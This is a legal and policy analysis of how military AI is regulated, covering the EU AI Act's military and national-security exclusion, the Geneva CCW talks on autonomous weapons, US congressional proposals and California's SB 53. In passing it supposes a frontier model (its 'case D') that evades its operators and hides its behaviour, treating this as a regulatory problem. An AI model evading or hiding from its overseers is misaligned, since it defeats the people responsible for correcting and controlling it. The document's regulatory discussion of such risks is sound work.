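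For surveillance, the reply that other law applies is strong in principle. Day and colleagues answer that data protection law has no list of banned practices, so somebody has to litigate each case on general principles, and that this has not prevented violations in the past. Hungary's 2021 child protection law is evidence for both sides. Teraz.sk's *Maďarský parlament zmenil zákon kritizovaný pre obmedzenia LGBTI* (2026) reports that the EU's top court ruled against the law in April 2026, and ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice* explains that the court found breaches of data protection law, among others. Parliament amended the law six months after the ruling, but the ruling came five years after Hungary adopted the law.

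The same reply is much weaker for catastrophes. Data protection law does not cover systems that process no personal data, such as the tool in case B, which reads radar and satellite signals. Human rights law protects life, but unlike the AI Act, it has no detailed rules for testing a product and keeping records before anyone uses it.

### Whether the Act's duties would prevent a disaster

A defender of the exclusion can also argue that the AI Act would do little to make a weapon safe, and much of the evidence for this comes from the exclusion's critics. Vogiatzoglou calls the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, transparency and security "very basic". Day and colleagues complain that companies can decide for themselves that a listed system is not high-risk, and that public bodies must list a system's possible effects on rights but need not judge whether those effects are acceptable.

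The objection is even stronger against simply deleting the exclusion. The Act's high-risk list covers areas such as biometrics, policing, migration and public benefits, but not weapons or military command. If legislators changed nothing else, the main duties would probably still not apply to the drones in case A or the warning tool in case B. Deletion would affect surveillance much more than warfare. Korff's proposal avoids this problem because it would expressly apply the high-risk duties to military systems.

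Still, weak duties are a reason to write better ones, and some existing duties would be useful in a ministry. If several NATO members use the same targeting software, a confidential incident report from one could warn the others of a fault. The Act's requirement to test the most capable general-purpose models for systemic risks is directly relevant to case D. Neither duty would guarantee safety, and a ministry might treat a completed form as proof that a system was safe. That risk exists with civilian products too, but lawmakers regulated them anyway.

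National parliaments could act without waiting for the EU. Danes je nov dan has asked Slovenia to define national security uses of AI narrowly, list public-sector systems, including those for national security, in a public register, and suspend any that violate fundamental rights. A national law would avoid the objection about the EU's powers, though military systems would need a closed register to protect secrets. The proposal mainly covers surveillance and policing, so a parliament that also wanted to prevent accidents with weapons would have to add rules on testing and incident reports.

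## The view that military AI needs binding rules of its own

Some people want binding law written specifically for military AI. They agree that a product-safety law is unsuitable for armies, but they do not want armies to set their own limits. The law could be a treaty between states or a statute that a parliament imposes on its own forces. Most of the effort so far has gone into a treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed in Geneva since 2014.

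Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but supporters of a treaty say it would add more specific rules. Their main argument, made in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that people who use an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to assess each particular attack, which is hard to do without those facts. Engineers could design weapons to meet a more specific rule, such as a maximum time for which a weapon may search for targets, and lawyers could check whether they comply.

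The ICRC wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose behavior users cannot predict, ban those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. In case A, the drones attack vehicles, so the ban on targeting people might not apply to them. The restrictions would limit where and for how long they could operate, and a swarm that strays out of its zone might well count as unpredictable.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

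The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention itself contains few rules about weapons. States add a protocol for each type of weapon they want to restrict, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on lasers designed to blind people, because it banned a weapon before any army had used it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

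The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The main military powers take part, which is an advantage because a rule they accepted would bind the armies most likely to field these weapons. But those powers can also block any rule stronger than they want.

A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. It is open to every party and also hears from the ICRC and campaigners. In 2023 the parties asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a draft and revised it after each round. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's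 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### What the experts agreed on

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. It also agreed on a shared description of autonomous weapons, which it had been unable to do for years. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The final version excludes attacks in which the person who plans or carries them out decides on the specific target and the timing.

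The agreed elements also describe how states should comply with humanitarian law when they use such weapons. A responsible human chain of command should be in charge, and people remain responsible for any attack. Commanders should set suitable limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily.

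If armies followed these elements, the accident in case A would be less likely. But none of them is binding, and the experts dropped much of what the treaty's supporters wanted, including a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC complained that the group had only reaffirmed general principles, without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict.

Several governments reacted to the report at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. France's delegate said the group still needed to work on subjects including legal reviews of modified weapons, the technical content of tests, and limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. The American delegate also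 wanted more work on how states should review modifications.

France's list matters a great deal for accidents. If an army tests and approves a drone in spring, then installs a new target-recognition model in summer, the drone it uses is no longer the one it approved. A treaty could require a new review after every significant change, but the experts have not agreed on which changes are significant.

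### The General Assembly vote

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a draft resolution that urged the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. 日本時事新聞 reports 163 votes in favor, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* also reports 163 in favor.

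The vote was for negotiations, which a government could support without having decided that the result must be binding. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 countries that have at some point supported a binding instrument. Both the vote and this count show a large majority, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige anyone to negotiate.

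### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a major review about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its scheduled end on the 20th into the early hours of the 21st. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations under way by the end of the year.

The United States argued for a non-binding document in a paper of 4 November. It said that states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had taken a similar position in September, when its delegate said that each state should decide what form human control takes.

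Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations on a binding protocol, with a draft ready within a year. They thought states should settle their remaining disagreements in the negotiations instead of discussing them all over again first. A slower version of this plan, with a deadline in 2028, was also on the table. The differences in working time are as telling as the deadlines:

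| Proposal | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Slower protocol plan | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

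The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument by the midpoint of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news summary that puts the number at nearly 100 and names the United States among the opponents.

The most detailed account of how the text changed over the last two days of the talks is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. On Thursday evening, the text still contained the word "negotiate", but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative. On Friday afternoon, it proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone at the talks seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then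 gave up the word "protocol", hoping to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

Løvold was not a neutral observer, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in the corridors. But the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed an important part of it. He told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference had settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

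Under the adopted mandate, the experts must write an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. They must also consider whether the law needs further development. Their first session starts on 1 March 2027, and in 2028 they will recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group still works by consensus, so the states that refused to negotiate in November can also block a recommendation for a protocol.

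Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls it a "significant achievement" but concedes that the glass may be half empty. The mandate is some progress, because the experts previously had to produce only the elements of an instrument and must now write one. But the conference did not decide the question that divides the two camps.

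### Weapons talks and other military AI

Even if the experts recommended a strong protocol in 2028, it would cover only a small part of military AI. It would leave out decision aids, such as a tool that recommends targets to an officer. The 20-second approvals that Mako and Al-Thani describe in Gaza would probably fall outside the agreed description if the operator really did choose each target and the time of the strike. A ministry that disliked the new rules might be tempted to add a quick human approval to each attack to avoid them.

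The warning tool in case B is another decision aid, and the convention does not cover nuclear weapons. The hacking agent in case C is harder to classify. It does, in a sense, select and attack targets, and people may die when a hospital loses its systems. But the agreed limits on area and duration suit a drone better than software that copies itself between networks. An agent that only gathers intelligence is not a weapon.

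The rules would not cover the model in case D while it writes reports or analyzes documents on a classified network. If engineers built the same model into a drone to choose targets, it would become part of an autonomous weapon, and the drone's makers and users would have to follow the rules. The company that trained the model would have no general duty to test it for attempts to evade control.

There is a gap even for drones, because the CCW applies to armed conflicts. The December 2025 draft ties its description of autonomous weapons to the convention's scope, though that wording is in brackets, which means diplomats have not settled it. An accident during a peacetime exercise might therefore fall outside the rules on use. In den Bosch said the agreed risk-reduction measures are relevant at several stages of a weapon's life. If a protocol made those measures binding, some duties would apply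 long before a war.

Supporters of the treaty reasonably reply that governments took more than a decade to agree on a description of one kind of system, and that adding nuclear warning, spying and general-purpose models would give opponents more reasons to delay. That justifies the narrow scope of the talks, but it leaves cases B, C and D for somebody else to deal with.

### Limits in American law

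A national legislature can limit its own military's use of AI without Russia's agreement. Members of the U.S. Congress proposed several such limits in 2026. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would require human involvement in the use of lethal force, bar the military from using AI to surveil Americans, and keep the launch of nuclear weapons under human control. Another Senate bill, S. 4656, concerns notifying the Department of Defense of AI incidents. Other proposals were for the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. Proposals have a better chance of becoming law as part of that act, because Congress passes one every year, whereas most separate bills never become law.

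The main advantage of these limits over the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons is that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. A president might still argue that Congress cannot tell the commander in chief how to fight a war. Congress has good answers, since the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces and control their funding.

Slotkin's three limits cover more kinds of activity than the Geneva talks do, but they fit the test cases less well than they first appear to. In case A, much depends on what counts as human involvement. The officer who launches the swarm is involved, but the accident still happens. A useful statute would have to specify what the officer must know and decide, and whether that applies to each target or to the whole operation.

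In case B, humans already control the launch, so requiring human control would not prevent the disaster. The danger is that they act on a false alarm from a machine. To address that, Congress would need rules on the warning system itself, such as requiring that an attack be confirmed with sensors that do not depend on the same software. Requiring human control would still rule out an even worse arrangement, in which a false alarm launched the missiles automatically.

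A limit on surveillance of Americans protects an important right, and it would apply to the kind of domestic surveillance that worries European civil liberties groups. But it does not stop an attack on a foreign network from spreading, as in case C.

Notice of incidents is the idea most relevant to case D. If a supplier discovers that its model has evaded its operators elsewhere, an early warning could lead the department to check its own copies. But notifying the department does not inform anyone outside it, and if the department discovers the problem itself, Congress and the public may not be told. Lawmakers could address this by requiring classified reports to the congressional committees that already oversee defense and intelligence. A reporting duty does not help while the model is successfully hiding its behavior, so a statute would also need to require testing.

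These proposals cover the government's use of AI, whereas the federal bills on commercial frontier models would regulate the companies that build them. The two kinds of law could complement each other, especially when a ministry adapts a company's model and each assumes that the other has tested the result.

### The problem of verification

Critics of binding rules worry that honest states would give up a useful weapon while others cheated, because limits on autonomy are hard to verify. Inspectors or satellites can count missiles, but autonomy is mostly software. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval today may attack on its own after an update tonight, and it will look the same. An inspector would have to examine the code, which no army wants to show, and could not be sure that the same code would be running next week.

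This fear has precedents. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran a huge weapons program for years. The treaty against chemical weapons does have a permanent inspectorate, but its inspectors look for chemicals and the plants that make them.

One reply is that states already accept many rules of war that nobody can verify in advance, including the laser protocol, which has no inspectors. Investigators usually learn of unlawful attacks afterwards, from wreckage, witnesses and records. Limits on use suit this kind of checking fairly well. If a protocol limited drones to a defined area for two hours, the wreck of a drone fifty kilometers outside it would be evidence of a breach. Tamper-resistant logs would help more, though a government at war will rarely hand them over to its enemies.

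States also have more incentive to cheat on some rules than on others. An army already has reason to avoid a weapon it cannot predict, because it may hit the army's own troops. It has less reason to give up one that reliably finds enemy soldiers, particularly when jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots. A ban on unpredictable weapons may therefore need less verification than a ban on targeting people.

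The American delegate suggested in September that states voluntarily share how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, to build confidence. This would be useful, but a state that wants to cheat can leave things out. The difficulty of verification is a serious objection to a treaty that bans possession of autonomous software. It is less serious for rules on how armies use weapons, and it hardly affects a national statute, because a legislature can give its own inspectors the necessary clearance.

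### States that refuse to join

The other main objection is that the states with the most advanced weapons may never join, which would create a real security problem for those that do. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five states that voted against the October resolution. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Japan's neighbors and its American ally stayed out, a protocol would bind Japan and leave the weapons around it unregulated. South Korea's delegate also wanted all the major states involved, and India's delegate warned against parallel sets of rules.

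Stop Killer Robots replies that willing states should go ahead anyway, and there is a way to start within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. By August, the campaign had counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, but some might not do so against American and Russian opposition. South Africa strongly supports negotiations but has warned against moving them outside the convention. Article 8 also helps more with starting talks than with finishing them, because states must adopt a new protocol the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

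A separate treaty would avoid the veto. Canada took this route with anti-personnel mines after the CCW agreed only on weaker rules in 1996. The United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting 1997 ban, but most other countries did, and production and trade fell sharply. The United States almost stopped using these mines for decades, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. A treaty can evidently influence even some states that reject it.

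Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, though, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, and probably sooner, since a state that needs drones that work despite jamming will not want to wait for its enemy to sign. The treaty would be most likely to last if it began with limits that armies can accept even when a rival does not, such as a ban on weapons whose behavior they cannot predict and a new review after major changes to a weapon.

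## How far the EU AI Act's exclusion reaches

The EU AI Act's exclusion, set out in the three sentences of Article 2(3), determines which European military and security systems have to meet civilian safety rules. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the text alongside Recital 24, a much longer explanation in the Act's preamble. Several rules that people attribute to the exclusion appear only in the recital, which helps judges interpret the Act but is not binding.

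### What Article 2(3) exempts

Under the opening of Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and must not affect the member states' powers over national security, whoever a state entrusts with the work. An intelligence service can therefore hire a contractor without losing this protection. But this clause protects governments' powers and does not mention armies or exempt any particular product, so a company could not easily use it to work out whether the Act covers its software.

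Under the exclusive-purpose test, a system is exempt "where and in so far" as somebody sells, supplies or uses it exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, with or without modification. Because of the words "in so far", the Act can cover one party and exempt another for the same software. For example, a company that sells satellite-image software to both farmers and armies has to comply with the Act, because it is not selling the software exclusively for military purposes. An army that uses its copy only to look for tanks is exempt.

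The last sentence of Article 2(3) covers AI systems that nobody sells or supplies in the EU. The Act normally applies to a foreign company if its system's output is used in the EU, so a Texan company that analyzed images on its own servers and sent the results to a European ministry might have to comply. The sentence exempts the company if the results are used in the EU only for military, defense or national-security purposes. A lawyer for the center-right EPP group in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that France could ask China to take satellite pictures and then buy the data. If the French government passed such data to ordinary police, the exemption would no longer apply, but the foreign supplier might never find out.

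The Act does not define "military", "defence" or "national security". ECNL observed in 2022 that the EU's treaties refer to "military" implications or those in the area of "defence", which seems to imply a difference, though nobody has explained what it is. The EU's highest court has defined national security, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) repeat that definition. The guidelines also state that the exemption depends on what a system is for, not on who operates it.

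Under that principle, the Act can cover soldiers as well as exempt companies. Recital 24 gives humanitarian work as an example of a purpose outside the exclusion. On this reading, an army that uses its drone software to find earthquake survivors would be using a civilian system. The Act would probably impose few duties in that case, because its main requirements apply only to listed high-risk uses.

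The principle is harder to apply to terrorism, because the police and an intelligence agency could be looking for the same bomber. According to the guidelines, the Act covers police who use AI to prevent crimes or protect public security, but not an intelligence agency that uses live face recognition to gather intelligence, or a company the agency hires to do so. In theory only the purpose matters, but in practice an official's employer will often be the best evidence of it. The guidelines also place Europol and the border agency Frontex inside the Act, presumably because the treaties leave national security to the member states rather than to EU agencies.

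Article 2(3) does not mention systems with several purposes, or systems whose purpose changes. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. This is true of the binding article, but Recital 24 does address them:

- If a company sells a system for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one, the system is inside the Act and the company must make it comply.
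- If somebody uses a military system for civilian work, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the user must make sure that the system complies.
- If an army adopts a civilian system, the army's use is exempt.

A court would probably accept most of this, because it follows fairly naturally from the words "exclusively" and "in so far". The weakest part is the statement that the user must make a borrowed military system comply, because nothing in Article 2(3) assigns that duty to anyone.

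### How the clause grew

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal exempted only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. It did not mention national security. The member states' governments added the national-security exclusion in the Council, where the country holding the rotating presidency writes the compromise texts.

Slovenia wrote the first of these texts in late 2021. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency's work* reported that the text clarified the exclusion of national security. The passages ECNL quotes from it already contain the argument, now in Recital 24, that international law is better suited to governing lethal force. France presented a full draft in June 2022, and the Czech presidency finished the work that autumn. The cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation laying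 down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2022) points out the new "explicit reference" to national security, defense and military purposes.

France pressed hardest for the exclusion, but according to the cover note, the ambassadors unanimously approved the whole compromise in November 2022. Whatever governments thought of the exclusion, none opposed sending the text to ministers because of it.

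The Council's version was broader than the final one because it exempted systems used for activities "concerning" the military, defense or national security, without requiring that they serve those purposes exclusively. The final text restored the word "exclusively". Negotiators reached their deal on 9 December 2023, and Parliament and the Council formally approved the Act in March and May 2024, according to European Sources Online. Recital 24 still lacks the word, so a government could cite it to argue for a wider exemption. That argument should fail because a recital cannot override the article it explains.

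In an article for Verfassungsblog, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the AI Act's exclusion clause to the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, a law on the confidentiality of electronic communications. In 2021 the Council proposed exempting national security work from that regulation, whether public or private bodies carried it out. Vogiatzoglou regards this exemption as national governments' response to a court defeat in 2020 and calls the AI Act's clause an almost verbatim copy of it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the ePrivacy proposal, so the clause became law only in the AI Act.

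The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties but left the exclusion in Article 2(3) unchanged. It amends other parts of Article 2, including the provisions on personal data and on products that have their own safety laws. It also changes what happens when a military system moves into civilian use, by giving the original supplier some new duties to help whoever takes over responsibility for the system.

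### The conflict with EU case law

In October 2020, the Court of Justice rejected an argument governments have often made, that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union puts all national security matters outside EU law. The case, *La Quadrature du Net*, concerned French and Belgian laws that required telecoms companies to store data on their customers' communications.

In paragraphs 102 to 104 of the judgment, the court held that EU privacy rules for telecoms apply when a government makes companies store or hand over such data, even for national security. The rules do not apply when the government's own agencies collect the data without requiring anything of the companies.

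Vogiatzoglou relies on this distinction to object that Article 2(3) exempts private companies as well as governments. Vogiatzoglou treats the court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act. A future ruling could therefore bring the Act's scope back into line with that case law. The court has also long held that governments may not interpret security exceptions to EU law broadly.

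A good reply to this argument is that the EU's own lawmakers decided what the AI Act would cover, whereas in *La Quadrature du Net* the court refused to let national governments escape a privacy law that already covered telecoms companies. The EU does not have to regulate everything its treaties allow it to regulate, and the judgment did not clearly require every EU law to cover security contractors. Constantino and van der Linden draw a more modest conclusion from paragraph 99, that the treaty did not require the exemption. This can be true even if the exemption is legal.

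A court is therefore more likely to interpret the exclusion narrowly than to strike it down. It could read "exclusively" to mean that security must be the only purpose, and require that purpose to fit the court's own definition of national security. Paragraph 135 of the judgment defines national security as the interest in protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including by preventing activities that could seriously destabilize a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. Paragraphs 136 and 137 add that such a threat must differ in nature and seriousness from the general, permanent risk of unrest or serious crime. In other cases the court has held that road safety and the administration of justice are not national security. A government that called a peaceful march a national-security threat would struggle to meet this test.

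The definition still overlaps with public security. Vogiatzoglou cites another EU regulation in which threats to public security include threats to the functioning of institutions and the survival of the population.

Vogiatzoglou's argument is much stronger for surveillance than for weapons. *La Quadrature du Net* was about companies that process people's data, and its definition covers national security, not the military. For military systems, Recital 24 gives a second justification: the treaties deal with the EU's defense policy in a separate chapter. The EU's court has very little power over that area. The case law therefore poses less legal risk to a company that makes missile guidance software than to one that makes face recognition for intelligence agencies.

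No court appears to have ruled on Article 2(3). The two-month period for challenging the Act directly ended in 2024, so the exclusion's scope will probably reach the Court of Justice only if a national court refers the question. That could happen if someone challenges a system and a government invokes the exclusion, but people rarely know when a government has used a secret system on them. Until then, the Commission and national regulators will interpret the clause, and Vogiatzoglou expects national approaches to differ.

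### A system that an army and the border police both use

A hypothetical company builds software that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage, and first sells it to its country's army. The army later lends it to the border police, and eventually the company sells a single version to both. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that border authorities use to detect or identify people, so the software is high-risk when the border police use it. Once the high-risk duties apply, the Act treats these three cases roughly as follows.

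| Step | Company | Army | Border police |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells the system to the army | No duties | No duties | Not involved |
| The army lends it to the border police | Possibly a duty to help the police comply | No duties for its own use | Must make sure the system complies before using it |
| The company sells one version to both | All the duties of a high-risk provider | No duties | The duties of a deployer |

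The first sale is exclusively military, so the Act does not require the company to keep a technical file or assess the risks, although its contract with the army may require something similar.

When a system excluded from the AI Act is lent to the police, even for a week, Recital 24 brings it under the Act. The Commission's guidelines require the police to check that the system complies before they use it. A deployer normally follows the provider's instructions, arranges human oversight and keeps records, but in this case nobody has done the provider's work of managing risks, checking the training data and assessing the product against the Act's requirements.

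Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The border police would probably have to take on these duties, even though they did not build the software and may know little about how it works.

The 2026 amendments could help the police, because Article 25(2) now requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. Regulators can fine a company that refuses. However, the duty does not apply if the company has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a contract that restricts the software to military use might well meet that condition. It is also unclear whether a company that sold an exempt system was ever a "provider" with duties under the Act. The police could therefore have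 to document a system when nobody is required to give them the information, and their only lawful option would then be not to use it.

Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees that somebody who repurposes a military system will follow the rules, and what happens if they don't. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public authorities, so the consequences for those authorities may depend on the country.

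The rules also depend on the date of the loan. The high-risk duties for border systems begin on 2 December 2027, so a loan today would be subject to little more than the Act's bans and a duty to support staff training. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments do not settle whether the police could claim this extra time because the army bought the software before December 2027. A regulator could answer that the company's sale of software for military use did not put a high-risk system on the market.

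The border police might instead say that they were protecting national security. Under the court's definition, ordinary illegal crossings would probably not qualify, because they are a permanent risk. A hostile state's organized attempt to destabilize the country by pushing people across its border might qualify. If the borrower were Frontex, it could not make this argument under the guidelines. If soldiers rather than police patrolled the border, the exclusion would not automatically apply, because using soldiers does not in itself make border control a military purpose.

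The single version for both customers is easier for the police. In a very similar example in the guidelines, a company that sells face recognition software for both law enforcement and national security has to make it comply with the Act. The company must now assess its product, document it and report serious incidents. The police have only a deployer's duties, which include assessing how their use affects people's rights.

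The army still has no duties under the Act, but it gets a product that somebody has tested and documented, so civilian law can make a military system safer without regulating the military. The benefit is limited because the company tests the software for finding people at a border, and the Act does not require anyone to test how well it chooses targets for an airstrike. The army may also modify the software, even by removing safeguards, without losing its exemption.

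Suppose the software then mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the army bombs it. The Act does not require the army to report this. If the company learns of the mistake, it is unclear whether it must report it, because the Act covers the product but not the army's use of it. The same fault could affect the police version, so regulators would have good reason to want the information.

The company could avoid this uncertainty by selling separate military and police versions, at extra cost. The Act does not specify how different the versions must be. Calling one copy a military edition should not be enough if the company sells identical software to the police, but no court has ruled on this.

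### Whether the exclusion covers models

The AI Act distinguishes between systems and models. A chatbot is a system, and the trained neural network that produces its answers is a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes Recital 97, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The exclusive-purpose test in Article 2(3) exempts only "AI systems", but the duties to test for systemic risk, reduce it and report serious incidents apply to companies that provide general-purpose models.

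The drafting history may explain the mismatch. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that general-purpose models were not in the Commission's first draft and that the Council and Parliament added them later. The Council's 2022 text had rules for "general purpose AI systems", so an exclusion for systems covered them too. When negotiators later wrote duties for models, they did not add models to the military exclusion.

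Lawmakers worded other exemptions more broadly than the military exclusion, which does not mention AI models. The cover note to the 2022 text describes an exemption for "AI systems and their outputs" used only for research and development. In the final Act, the exemptions for scientific research and for development before a product goes on sale both mention "AI systems or AI models". A judge who compared these provisions could reasonably conclude that lawmakers left models out of the military exclusion on purpose, but they may also have forgotten them. An official who attended the last negotiations told Maggiore and colleagues that everyone was exhausted and that discussion of the Act's bans only began at six in the morning.

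A company that has put a commercial model on the EU market fairly clearly keeps its duties under the Act even if one of its customers is an army. If the model sometimes tries to evade its operators, the company should look for that problem and reduce it, which also helps the army. But the system the army builds around the model is exempt if it is exclusively military. The Commission's AI Office can question the company about the model, but the Act gives the Office no obvious right to inspect the army's system.

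An adapted copy is a harder case. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, generally treat someone who modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that the original training took. An army that trained a model further on its own documents would usually stay well below this threshold. If the original developer did the extra training, the guidelines would normally treat the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer might then have to consider the military copy in its own risk assessment. This duty could be important in case D, where a company adapts a frontier model for a classified network. But the guidelines are not binding, and the government could invoke the competence clause to stop the company from telling the AI Office anything about the copy.

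A model made only for an army is the hardest case. Three things matter.

One question is whether anyone has placed the general-purpose model on the EU market. Springlex (2024), an online edition of the Act, defines this as making the model available there for the first time. For systems, the Commission's guidelines on banned practices explain that this means supplying the product commercially, whether for money or for free. A company that sells a model to a defense ministry seems to meet that description. An army that trains a model for itself does not sell anything, although the definition of a provider in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* includes public authorities. Recital 97 also treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, apart from some internal uses. It is unclear whether this applies when the system itself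 is exempt.

The model must also be general-purpose, meaning it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model that only recognizes radar signals would not qualify, however dangerous a mistake might be. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that a biological model that could make bioweapons easier to develop also seems to fall outside the systemic-risk rules, partly because of ambiguities in the Act. A language model that helps officers write plans, translate messages and program computers would be much more likely to count as general-purpose.

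It is unclear whether the exclusion covers such a model when a company sells it to an army in the EU. Read literally, the exclusive-purpose test does not cover it, and the EU court's tendency to interpret security exceptions narrowly supports that reading. But it would be odd to exempt a weapon from the Act and still regulate the model inside it, and Recital 24's reasons for leaving lethal force to international law apply equally to models. The competence clause also applies to the whole Act, including its rules on models, although it mentions only national security.

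A court would probably find a way to exempt a secret model that a government had ordered for its own defense. It might be less willing to exempt a general-purpose model that a company sold to several European armies as an ordinary commercial product. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its own interpretation, but its 2025 guidelines on banned practices explain the military exclusion only for AI systems, not for models.

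## What California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out

The EU AI Act has separate rules for systems and models, so it is unclear whether its military exclusion covers models. California's and New York's frontier laws avoid that problem because they regulate only models and the companies that train them. Neither law exempts a model just because a military uses it. Both exclude the federal government's lawful activities from the risks that companies must consider, and some federal contracts also override California's law.

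Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers run the same models there as everywhere else. A company that writes one safety framework for all three states will probably use their definition of catastrophic risk throughout.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for "critical harms", to be able to shut them down, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the definition made no exception for harm caused by the federal government.

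Under section 22603(j) of the bill, a developer's duties did not apply where they would "strictly conflict" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. The duties still applied to any use that was not the subject of a federal contract, even if a federal agency had already developed, trained or used the same model. A company that adapted a model for the Navy and then sold it to banks would have had to meet all the duties for the banks' version.

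SB 53, which became law in 2025, replaced most of these duties with publishing and reporting requirements. It kept the contract clause, now section 5(d), and broadened it. The SB 1047 clause could suspend only the developer's safety duties, whereas the SB 53 clause can suspend any part of the act, including its whistleblower protections. SB 53 also dropped the sentence about other uses. That probably changes little, because a clause that applies only "to the extent" of a conflict should still leave the banks' version covered, but California's Attorney General can no longer cite a sentence that says so.

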